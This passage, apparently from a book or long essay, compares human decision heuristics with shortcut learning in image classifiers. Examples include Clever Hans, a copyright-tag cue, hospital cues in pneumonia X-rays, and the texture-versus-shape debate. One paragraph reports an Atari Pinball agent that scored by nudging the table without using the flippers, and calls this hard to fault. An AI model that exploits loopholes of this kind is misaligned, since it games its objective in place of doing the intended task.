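Researchers on heuristics answer the equivalent objection about people by trying to specify in advance which environments suit which rules. For take-the-best, Gigerenzer gives three conditions and says that any one of them is enough. The easiest to state concerns how quickly the cue weights fall. If a weighted sum gives four yes-or-no cues the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three add up to 7 and can never outweigh the first. The same holds further down the list, so take-the-best, which checks the cues in that order, agrees with the weighted sum whenever a cue discriminates. With weights of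 4, 3, 2 and 1, the last three cues can outweigh the first, and the two methods sometimes disagree. Gigerenzer reports that the three conditions are common in a large and varied collection of data sets.

Hertwig and colleagues also list sample size, how far cues duplicate one another, and how well the cues predict the outcome as conditions that matter. But they want researchers to explain what produces these environmental structures, so that they can predict behaviour from an environment rather than only describe the two together.

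The reply works for take-the-best because someone can check the cue weights before running the contest. Fabi and Hagendorff offer no comparable check for networks. They infer that a network's rule suits its training data from the network's good performance on that data. Geirhos and colleagues identify four influences that could be the start of a proper theory, but they say that the interactions between training method and design are poorly understood and that strong claims are possible only in simple cases.

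The label "ecologically rational" would mean more if a rule had to do at least as well as its alternatives to earn it, as in the contests between take-the-best and regression. Suppose that grass identifies cows correctly 95 per cent of the time, and that a rule based on the animal, which the network could have learned from the same photographs, is right 99 per cent of the time. By this stricter standard the grass rule is a mistake, and a test on photographs similar to the training set could show it, without adding photographs of cows in unusual settings such as beaches.

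### Which environment?

Suppose you are choosing between a Volvo and a Saab. Records of several hundred cars show that Volvos break down less often, but a neighbour's new Volvo broke down yesterday. Gigerenzer agrees that you should probably still buy the Volvo, since one more breakdown hardly changes the record. Now suppose you are deciding whether to let your child swim in a river or climb trees. The record shows one accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees, but yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. The rule "go by the latest report" is bad for choosing the car but good for choosing where the child plays, because the crocodile is a reason to think that the environment has changed.

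Ecological rationality seems easy to judge in the two examples because we know enough about cars and crocodiles to say which environment we are in. A network has at least three candidate environments: the training data, the cases people will actually use it on in deployment, and the designers' task, which may cover cases that appear in neither of the first two. The metal token does well on the training data, and whether it does well in deployment depends on which hospital uses the network. It fails on the designers' task because it carries no information about a patient's lungs.

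A model can also fit both its training data and the setting where it is used, yet fail at the task its designers intended. If Amazon's recruiters had gone on choosing people as before, the hiring tool might have continued to predict their decisions accurately, but it would still have been bad at finding strong candidates. Testing it on shifted data would not have revealed the problem if the test scored it against the recruiters' own choices.

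The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a related objection about people, arguing that heuristics succeed mainly in environments that do not respond or compete. "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another," he wrote. Hertwig and colleagues answer with a computer tournament in which ten strategies, from very simple rules to the standard solution of game theory, played one another in 969 environments. These differed in the number of available moves, how far the players' interests agreed, and how many of the payoffs were hidden, from none to 80 per cent. The organisers scored each strategy against all opponents equally, against its toughest opponent, and across many mixtures of opponents. Hertwig and colleagues think that simple heuristics may be especially robust in such settings. Abstract games are very different from catching liars, but testing a rule in many environments shows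 better than a contest in one chosen environment where the rule succeeds and how badly it can fail.

Engineers could describe a classifier the same way, by reporting its score on the matched test and its worst score across a range of shifted tests. They would still have to choose the range, and the critics' choice is not neutral, because Geirhos and colleagues recommend shifted tests on which most current models struggle. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but they are chosen for their difficulty, so a network's failures on them are weak evidence of how often it will fail in ordinary use.

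The environments in which people learn a rule and later use it usually overlap a good deal. Engineers can separate the two completely by training a network on one hospital's scans and using it at another. Whether a rule is ecologically rational depends on the environment in which it is used, so the token rule was ecologically rational at the first hospital but is not at the second. A defender of the adaptive reading can still say that the network learned sensibly from its examples, but sensible learning is no reason for the second hospital to rely on the rule.

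## Clever Hans predictors and cues left by data collection

A Clever Hans predictor is a model that gets its right answers from a cue unrelated to the task. It is named after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic. The metal token on chest X-rays, for example, could help a network predict pneumonia only because researchers had pooled scans from hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. Grass is a cue to cows for a more stable reason, since cows eat it. The adaptive reading seems to cover both cues equally, because both are valid in their training distributions, but a cue that exists only because of how the data were gathered may not deserve to be called adaptive.

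### The horse and his questioners

Hans answered questions by tapping his forefoot. His owner, Mr von Osten, believed that he had taught the horse to read, count and calculate. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the tests that he and his colleagues ran in 1904. They alternated questions whose answers the questioner knew with ones he couldn't answer, so that fatigue could not explain the horse's failures. In the addition tests, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a different number in the horse's ear, so only Hans could have known the total.

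| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89 per cent of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not. He was responding to movements of the questioner's head. After asking a question, the questioner bent slightly forward without meaning to, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could get Hans to tap any number by making these movements on purpose, and could spoil an answer by suppressing them. Observers with stopwatches also checked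 whether the questioner's head moved before the horse's hoof. It did in at least 92 per cent of the tests in which Pfungst asked the questions, but the timings for von Osten, whose movements were smaller, were much less consistent.

Questioners who already knew the answers gave Hans bread or carrots when he was right. The upward jerk of the questioner's head was therefore an excellent cue, and "tap until the head goes up" is about as frugal as the gaze heuristic. Pfungst saw the same movements in several questioners besides the owner. But the cue depended on the testing procedure, in which someone who knew the answer stood where the horse could see him. This was easy to overlook. Hans once named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner had not worked out, and it turned out that the horse's keeper was present and knew those four.

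### A tag on the horse photographs

Pfungst found the cue by changing the conditions one at a time. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used heat maps to decide which conditions to change. Their method starts from a classifier's score for an answer such as "horse" and works backwards through the calculation, dividing the score among the inputs to each step until every pixel p has a share R:

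sum of R(p) over all pixels = f(x)

Here f(x) is the score for image x. Colouring each pixel by its share gives a map of the parts of the image that supported the answer.

A deep network and a Fisher vector classifier were almost equally good at recognising horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, with average precision of 81.6 and 80.5 per cent. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarises local patterns in each area of the image and then weighs the summaries. Heat maps showed how much each part of an image contributed to the classification. The deep network's heat map was strongest on the horse and rider, but the older model's was strongest in the lower left corner, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which nobody had noticed when setting up the benchmark.

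When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the older model no longer recognised a horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older model switched from "car" to "horse". Like the national-capital cue for German cities, the tag could help in only a minority of cases. For many horse photographs without a tag, the older model used hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping.

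The same model identified boats largely by the water beneath them, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Boats float on water everywhere, whereas the tag was an oddity of one collection, but a model trained only on that collection cannot distinguish the two kinds of cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the deep network's better behaviour partly to its earlier training on ImageNet, a separate, larger and more varied collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses.

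The deep network accepted only square images, so the engineers padded the others by repeating the pixels at their edges. In photographs of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps by eye, and found it only after a program had sorted the maps into clusters. The padding was added during data preparation, but it was informative because it copied the sky around the aeroplanes.

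### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Most retellings simplify the hospital case that Fabi and Hagendorff compare to the gaze heuristic. The case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.

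A network trained only to identify which hospital a scan came from was correct for 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai's test scans and 99.95 per cent of the NIH's. The metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right was an especially strong cue, but removing it would not have hidden the hospital. When a sample of NIH scans was divided into 49 regions, about 36 regions per scan, on average, were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty.

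The pneumonia counts show how much the hospital alone can predict.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 |

Suppose someone draws one scan with pneumonia and one without, and has to say which is which. The scan with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai with probability 14,515 / 15,868, or 0.915. The other comes from the NIH with probability 110,767 / 138,648, or 0.799. Both are true in 73.1 per cent of such pairs, and choosing the Mount Sinai scan is then correct. The hospitals are the other way round in only 1.7 per cent of pairs. By the formula that Gigerenzer and Goldstein used for cities, the validity of the hospital cue is

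v = 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.017) ≈ 0.98

The cue also discriminates in about 75 per cent of pairs, far more often than the soccer cue. In the remaining quarter, both scans come from the same hospital and the chooser has to guess. The overall success rate, called the AUC, is therefore about 0.86, compared with 0.5 for pure guessing. Zech and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.861 on their test scans with a model that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital.

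Within Mount Sinai, all scans share the same hospital cue, so it can't distinguish one patient from another and its AUC falls to 0.5. The cue is so valid in the pooled data set because patients there are compared across hospitals, whereas a doctor at Mount Sinai only has to compare Mount Sinai's own patients.

The networks trained to detect pneumonia had the following AUCs:

| Training scans | Pooled test | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
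|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals looked excellent on the pooled test, but within each hospital it did about as well as a network trained there alone. So its advantage probably came from telling the hospitals apart. Still, it had clearly learned something besides the hospital, since hospital identity cannot produce an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai. It also scored higher than either of the other networks in Indiana, although Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia and the estimate is uncertain (0.745 to 0.885). Geirhos and colleagues' summary, that the network did well "without learning much about pneumonia at all", is too strong. A fairer criticism is that testing the network on the same mix of hospitals it was trained on made a mediocre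 detector look very good.

Zech and colleagues also varied the strength of the cue directly. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5 per cent of each group had pneumonia. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The values in the column for the hospital alone can be calculated from the pneumonia rates at each hospital.

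| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Hospital alone, pooled | Network, pooled | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a better cue, scores on the pooled test rose and scores in Indiana tended to fall. The adaptive reading predicts this pattern, which is better evidence than the original comparison because the researchers controlled the rates. They inferred the networks' reliance on the hospital from these scores and did not measure it separately.

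The original difference in rates had at least two likely causes. Most of Mount Sinai's scans came from portable machines, which staff used for inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai also labeled scans more liberally, counting a scan as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The difference between patients is real and might last for years, but the difference in labeling could make the hospital predictive of the label even if patients everywhere were equally ill.

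Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their portable scans apart without error. Pneumonia rates were 41.1 per cent on the wards and 32.8 per cent in the emergency department, so the scanner was a weak cue to pneumonia.

### Cues inherited from models trained without labels

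Many current systems begin with a model trained on many images without task labels. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and engineers train small classifiers on these lists for particular tasks. A cue that dominates the representation can affect every classifier built on it.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 detector using representations from PubMedCLIP, a model that had learned to match medical images with their captions. They used scans from two sources: an older NIH collection with no COVID cases, and a newer collection shared on GitHub with both positive and negative cases. The detector's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 per cent. It classified every NIH scan correctly but wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 COVID-negative GitHub scans (40 per cent) as positive.

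A classifier using only the source of each scan would have done nearly as well. The test set contained 70 positive scans, all from GitHub, and 70 negative ones, 45 of them from the NIH. Labelling every GitHub scan positive and every NIH scan negative would correctly classify all the positive scans and 45 of the negative ones, for an average accuracy of 82.1 per cent. Heat maps for pairs of images showed that PubMedCLIP rated COVID scans as similar partly because they carried similar written annotations.

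Kauffmann and colleagues found a related weakness in CLIP, a general model trained to match images with text. A classifier built on it distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0 per cent accuracy, but this fell to 80.5 per cent when the researchers put a logo on every picture. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text restored accuracy with the logos to 85.0 per cent. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, did not depend on the logo. On photographs of fish, however, they responded to the people holding the fish, and their accuracy fell by 3.6 and 7.5 percentage points on a set balanced so that every picture contained a person.

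The researchers conclude that these effects come less from the data than from the learning method. This is plausible for CLIP, because text in an image often helps to match the image with its caption. Attending to text was useful for that task but became a problem when CLIP's representation was used to classify trucks. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the picture helps with this. For the COVID detector, the data seem at least as important, since the researchers had deliberately taken all the positive cases from one source.

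Their other main example concerns factory inspection, where a model learns what undamaged products look like and flags anything too different. One simple model missed 4 per cent of defects, but it missed 26 per cent after the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which removed fine visual noise. The noise had been adding to the scores the model used to detect defects, and blurring the images beforehand largely fixed the problem. The model was fragile, but this is a doubtful case of cue use, because the noise seems to have raised scores generally instead of marking defects. The paper's claim to have shown Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning "for the first time" is also overstated. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them, at least in some cases, in every detection model it examined.

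Larger medical models have the same difficulty with hospitals. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models that produce representations of tissue slides, which look slightly different between hospitals because of staining and other procedures. The medical centre was easier to predict from the representations than the type of cancer. When classifiers mistook one cancer for another, the errors traced back to images of the wrong cancer from the same centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the centre was predictable with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy for all but one of the ten models, and a later analysis of 20 models found none that was fully robust. In that analysis, models with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69). Correcting both the stains and the representations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy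 between centres.

Heat maps do not always reveal such cues. *Mask of Truth* describes experiments that covered different parts of medical images to test what networks could still classify. The experiments found strong evidence of shortcuts on chest X-rays. For glaucoma detection on photographs of the eye, accuracy showed no sign of a shortcut, but a heat map centred on the right region could not rule one out, because a network may use the wrong feature within that region.

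### Lasting regularities and sampling accidents

One way to sort these cues is to imagine a second team independently gathering data for the same task. In its photographs, most cows would still stand on grass and most boats would still be on water, because these are lasting regularities in the world. Its horse photographs would probably not carry the copyright tag, which was a valid cue only because of where one set of photographs happened to come from.

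A test set drawn from the same source as the training set reveals overfitting, but not accidental cues that sampling left in both sets. The tag appeared on training and test photographs alike, so using it improved the model's test score.

Many real cues come partly from how the dataset was made and partly from the world. The blue padding combined an engineer's choice with a fact about aeroplanes, and Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate combined looser labels with sicker patients. A cue can also be useless without being accidental. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse, and Zech and colleagues note that cues of this sort may work at many hospitals. The association between tubes and collapsed lungs is as lasting as the one between cows and grass, but it doesn't help the patients who most need a diagnosis, because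 they don't have a tube yet.

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a similar case, a network that scored highly at Atari Pinball by repeatedly nudging the table without using the flippers. They call this a rational choice for scoring, though a real pinball machine would soon have ended the player's turn. The loophole would have lasted until somebody changed the software. If the aim was a high score in that program, it is hard to fault the strategy.

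On the adaptive reading, all these cues can count as valid relative to the training distribution, but the comparison with the gaze heuristic is much weaker for sampling accidents. Keeping the angle of gaze constant works because of geometry that holds for every ball and every field, whereas the hospital cue worked because data from two institutions with different patients and labelling habits were combined in one file. Nothing in training leads a network to favor cues with a stable basis over sampling accidents unless its examples come from sources with different accidents.

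Theories of human heuristics only partly address this problem. Gigerenzer and Brighton's account of variance covers chance patterns in small samples, as when someone who knows six cities draws the wrong conclusion about soccer teams. Those patterns change from sample to sample and fade as cases accumulate. Gigerenzer and Brighton's formula for prediction error assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so under it the copyright tag would be part of the true pattern. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also calculated their cue validities over all 83 cities, so a misleading selection of cities could not affect them.

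A closer counterpart is the unintended cue learning of comparative psychology, in which an experimenter builds the animal's environment and accidentally includes an extra cue. Hans learned from such an environment, and so did the rats that smelled the paint. People can also be misled by how their environment was put together. A doctor who has worked only in a specialist clinic may overestimate how often a cough means a rare disease, because other doctors have already sent the ordinary coughs home. Psychologists have long studied such biased samples, but the fit between a heuristic and its environment does not by itself show whether the sample is biased. It would help to explain what produces the environment's structure, as Hertwig and colleagues ask researchers to do. Cows stand on grass because they graze, so the next herd probably will too, whereas the explanation for the tag gives no reason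 to expect it on a horse photographed by anyone else.

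## Texture and background in image recognition

Unlike the copyright tag, surface texture and background scenery are lasting cues. Cats, for example, have fur in photographs from any source. The adaptive reading is therefore most likely to hold for these cues. Testing it requires measuring how well each cue predicts the label in the training data and how much networks rely on that cue. Researchers still disagree about how much networks rely on texture.

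### Elephant skin on a cat

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) rely more on shape or texture to recognise objects. A common account holds that they rely on shape, detecting edges first and then combining them into parts such as wheels. The test used cue conflicts, images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

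The team collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. Animal textures were typically patches of skin or fur, while bottle textures were photographs of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. A style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, then made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. One shows a cat with an elephant's skin. The researchers excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

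Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right answer. The table gives the shares of answers that matched the shape and the texture, leaving out answers that matched neither.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
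| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

A substantial number of answers matched neither cue because many of the images were hard to recognise. When the researchers asked another group of people to ignore shape and go by texture, these participants still often chose shape. But people had spent their lives looking at objects, while the networks were trained only on a set of photographs.

The researchers then made texture an invalid cue by repainting every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Objects kept their shapes, but their surfaces no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose shape in 81 per cent of the conflict answers, compared with 22 per cent for one trained on the original photographs. The two networks had the same design, so the earlier preference for texture must have depended on the training data, as the adaptive reading predicts.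 Geirhos and colleagues describe texture as a possible shortcut, and ask why a network should learn much else if texture is enough.

A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary photographs and versions with altered textures, and then further on ordinary photographs alone, classified 76.7 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 76.1 per cent for the standard network. If a rule has to do at least as well as its alternatives to count as ecologically rational, the standard network's reliance on texture may have fallen slightly short. The difference is small, though, and the first network had also trained for longer.

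Adding repainted images to the ordinary training images made networks more resistant to noise, fog, pixelation and similar damage. The average error score on damaged images (lower is better) was 69.3 for a network trained on the mixture and 76.7 for the standard network. A network trained only on repainted images scored 77.3, so a strong preference for shape did not by itself protect against damage.

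### What small patches can do

The experiment with repainted images shows that networks drop texture when it stops predicting the label, but not how well it predicts the label in ordinary photographs. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured something close to this. They altered a ResNet-50 so that it could use only one small square of the image at a time, and called the result a BagNet. For every patch p, a BagNet calculates how strongly the patch supports each class c. It then averages this evidence e over all N patches:

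score for class c = (1/N) × sum of e(c, p) over all patches p

A BagNet averages the evidence from image patches without regard to where they are, so five separate wheels get a higher bicycle score than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers often count an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. By this measure, a BagNet with patches 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2 per cent of the image, was right for 87.6 per cent of test photographs. With patches 17 pixels wide it scored 80.5 per cent, about as good as AlexNet. An unaltered ResNet-50 scores 92.9 per cent. Local structure is therefore a very good cue in ImageNet, though a network that uses nothing else scores about five percentage points below ResNet-50, even with the larger patches.

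Local structure includes more than texture. BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks, and so confused them with storks. They recognised book jackets by the printed text, which led to mistakes with T-shirts and websites. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers in front of something greenish, because anglers often pose with their catch. A flamingo has its beak in any setting, but fingers are a good cue for tench only in photographs that people take to show off a fish.

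Brendel and Bethge found some evidence that other networks also rely on small patches, which the BagNet's accuracy alone does not prove. When an algorithm scrambled the overall shapes in photographs but kept the local patterns, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found many of the scrambled images very hard to identify. VGG-16's class scores also correlated at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet. Brendel and Bethge then covered parts of images one at a time and all together. In VGG-16, the effect of covering one part hardly depended on whether they had also covered another part more than 30 pixels away. It depended more in deeper and more accurate networks, which therefore resemble BagNets less.

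### Faults in the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that people usually misinterpret the cue-conflict experiment. It shows which cue a network follows when two cues disagree. The network may follow a cue because that cue is conspicuous, even if the network depends mainly on something else in ordinary photographs.

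They also find three faults in the experiment. First, the texture pictures contained more than texture. A "chair texture" made from a photograph of chairs, for example, contains colours and recognisable bits of chair. Second, the program spread the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupied only the middle, so a network that adds up local evidence received far more evidence for the texture. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes, so anyone in doubt could match the image to a shape.

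Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, support the complaint about the images with a study in which 88 people named either the shape or the texture in conflict images. They measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. In a new set of images that they built with cleaner cues, it was 0.98 and 0.80. If people cannot agree on the texture, their choice of shape is less informative than it looks.

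The usual score also doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent gets the same score as one that manages 80 and 20 per cent. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks answer with any ImageNet label, the networks named the shape in 4 per cent of the old conflict images, on average, and the texture in 21 per cent. The other three-quarters of the answers matched neither. With the cleaner images, the figures were 46 per cent for shape and 63 per cent for texture, but they don't compare the two cues directly because they come from separate groups of categories, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture.

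### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose weakening one cue and measuring how much accuracy a network loses. They cut a photograph into tiles and shuffle them, which breaks up shape but leaves texture intact. A three-by-three grid disrupts the overall outline, while a six-by-six grid also disrupts parts such as ears and wheels. They weaken texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but largely preserves edges, and they remove colour by converting the picture to grey.

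Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs into 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second, and chose from a grid of written category names. The table shows what share of their original accuracy the people and networks each kept.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
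| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80 per cent of its accuracy on images with little texture but only 28 per cent on images without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. People also did worst without local shape, but their accuracy fell far less. Two newer convolutional networks kept 62 and 65 per cent of their accuracy without local shape, but recent networks vary widely, from 22 per cent for MobileNetV3 to 76 per cent for CLIP.

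Poor performance on shuffled photographs can be reconciled with the BagNet results. In a six-by-six grid each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling cuts through about 98 per cent of the patches that a BagNet with 33-pixel patches would use. A network could therefore ignore an object's outline entirely and still do badly on the shuffled photographs.

The photographs were not typical, because Burgert and colleagues mostly chose those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, which may favour networks of that type. When they ran the test with a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept an average of 62 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 24 per cent without local shape. Local shape still mattered more than texture, but removing texture reduced accuracy a good deal more than it did for the selected photographs, where 80 per cent was kept.

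Shuffling also adds straight edges between tiles. When the researchers drew the edges of an eight-by-eight grid onto intact photographs, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54, compared with 0.07 when they shuffled the tiles. The grid lines alone therefore caused a large part of the damage, although they also interrupt some real contours. This makes the improvement from 28 to 62 per cent between the two ResNet-50s harder to interpret, because the newer network had already been trained on images with false edges. Its training procedure pastes rectangles from one photograph into another and blanks out other rectangles. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such overlap between training and test images may affect their results.

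The more basic difficulty is that the two treatments may not be equally severe. By the researchers' own measures, the shuffled photographs kept 18 per cent of their shape information, while the filtered ones kept 52 per cent of their texture. A network would look more dependent on shape simply because shuffling removed more shape than filtering removed texture.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, take up this point. They note that measures like these cannot be compared with one another. Moving a photograph five pixels sideways, for example, sharply lowers its score for preserved shape, although the object is as recognisable as before. They wanted a common scale for how much harder a treatment makes it to tell the categories apart. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements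 and calculate

J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

When J is large, the cats lie close together and far from the trucks. The damage done by a treatment is then

damage = 1 − J(treated) / J(original)

Jiang and colleagues blurred photographs to weaken texture, warped them to weaken shape, and compared networks at equal levels of damage. A fall in J from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, is damage of 0.25. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy on the blurred photographs than on the warped ones, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape.

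The correction is needed, but Jiang and colleagues changed the treatments as well as the scale. They warped images instead of shuffling tiles, which avoids creating false edges, but they also used ordinary blur instead of a filter that preserves real edges. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, ordinary blur preserved 66 per cent of the shape information and the filter preserved about 80 per cent, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may be loss of shape. Jiang and colleagues' scale also depends on the measurements they chose, which may miss information that a network uses. They limit their conclusion to the treatments they tested.

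The evidence indicates that standard convolutional networks depend on small-scale structure (both surface patterns and small parts of objects) much more than people do. Nobody has shown convincingly which of the two matters more. This uncertainty is less of a problem for the adaptive reading than for the texture hypothesis, because BagNets show that surface patterns and small object parts together predict the label very well.

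### Photographs, medical scans and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues' work also bears on the prediction that cue use differs between domains. They trained ResNet-50s on 15 collections: five of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite and aerial images. The collections have different numbers of classes, so the researchers adjusted for guessing:

relative accuracy = (A(treated) − A(chance)) / (A(original) − A(chance))

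If a network's accuracy falls from 90 to 50 per cent on a ten-class task, where guessing gives 10 per cent, its relative accuracy is 40/80, or 0.5.

On everyday photographs, losing local shape impaired networks the most, and losing colour hardly affected them. Networks for medical images generally depended more on colour, though they varied a lot. Networks for satellite images also depended on colour, and they depended on texture more than the others did. These differences make sense because a field or a housing estate seen from above is largely a pattern, and pathologists stain tissue so that colour will be informative.

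Classes within ImageNet differ in a similar way. The ResNet-50 needed local shape least for classes such as zebras, corn, spider's webs, guacamole and stone walls, most of which have a distinctive surface. A zebra's stripes, for example, are probably the best cue for recognizing it.

However, satellite networks that started from a network already trained on ImageNet were somewhat more sensitive to the loss of shape than those that did not. In some cases they also lost up to 20 per cent less accuracy when the researchers removed texture or colour. These networks had adapted to the satellite images but still relied partly on cues that had worked on photographs of dogs and cars.

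The differences between domains fit the prediction, but they cannot establish that the networks use cues in proportion to their validity, because Burgert and colleagues did not measure validity. A network for classifying blood cells, for example, might fail without colour because colour is the best cue to the type of cell, or because the shape of the nucleus is just as good a cue but harder to extract. Only the first explanation fits the claim that networks favour the more valid cue. The treatments may also differ in strength between domains. Smoothing away fine detail probably destroys more of an image of a ploughed field than of a bus, and removing colour does not change the chest X-rays that make up one of the medical collections.

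Burgert and colleagues removed two cues at once from everyday photographs. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very poorly with only colour. But these networks had been trained on complete photographs, so the test measures which cues they relied on rather than which they could have learned to use. To estimate each cue's validity, someone would have to train new networks on that cue alone in each domain and test how well they perform.

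### Backgrounds without the object

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how well backgrounds alone predict an object's class. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle, then removed the object from each photograph and filled the gap with black or with a strip of the surrounding scenery. Networks trained on the resulting images classified around 40 to 50 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Scenery alone would probably give slightly lower accuracy, because the size of the gap also reveals something about the object.

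To measure how much ordinary networks use background information, the team pasted objects onto new backgrounds. Some backgrounds came from another photograph of the same class, so a dog might move from one lawn to another, while others came from a randomly chosen class. Both kinds of image show traces of the pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them reflects the background's class.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Background from same class | Background from random class | Gap |
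|---|---|---|---|
| Nine broad classes | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |
| All of ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |

In about eight out of nine images with a random background, the object and the background indicate different classes. Both networks still got about three-quarters of them right, so the object usually determined the answer. That is sensible, because the object is a much better cue. Xiao and colleagues also found that, for 87.5 per cent of objects, at least one background made a network give the background's class as its answer. But they searched for the most misleading background for each object, so this figure is a poor guide to how often a network would go wrong with a randomly chosen background.

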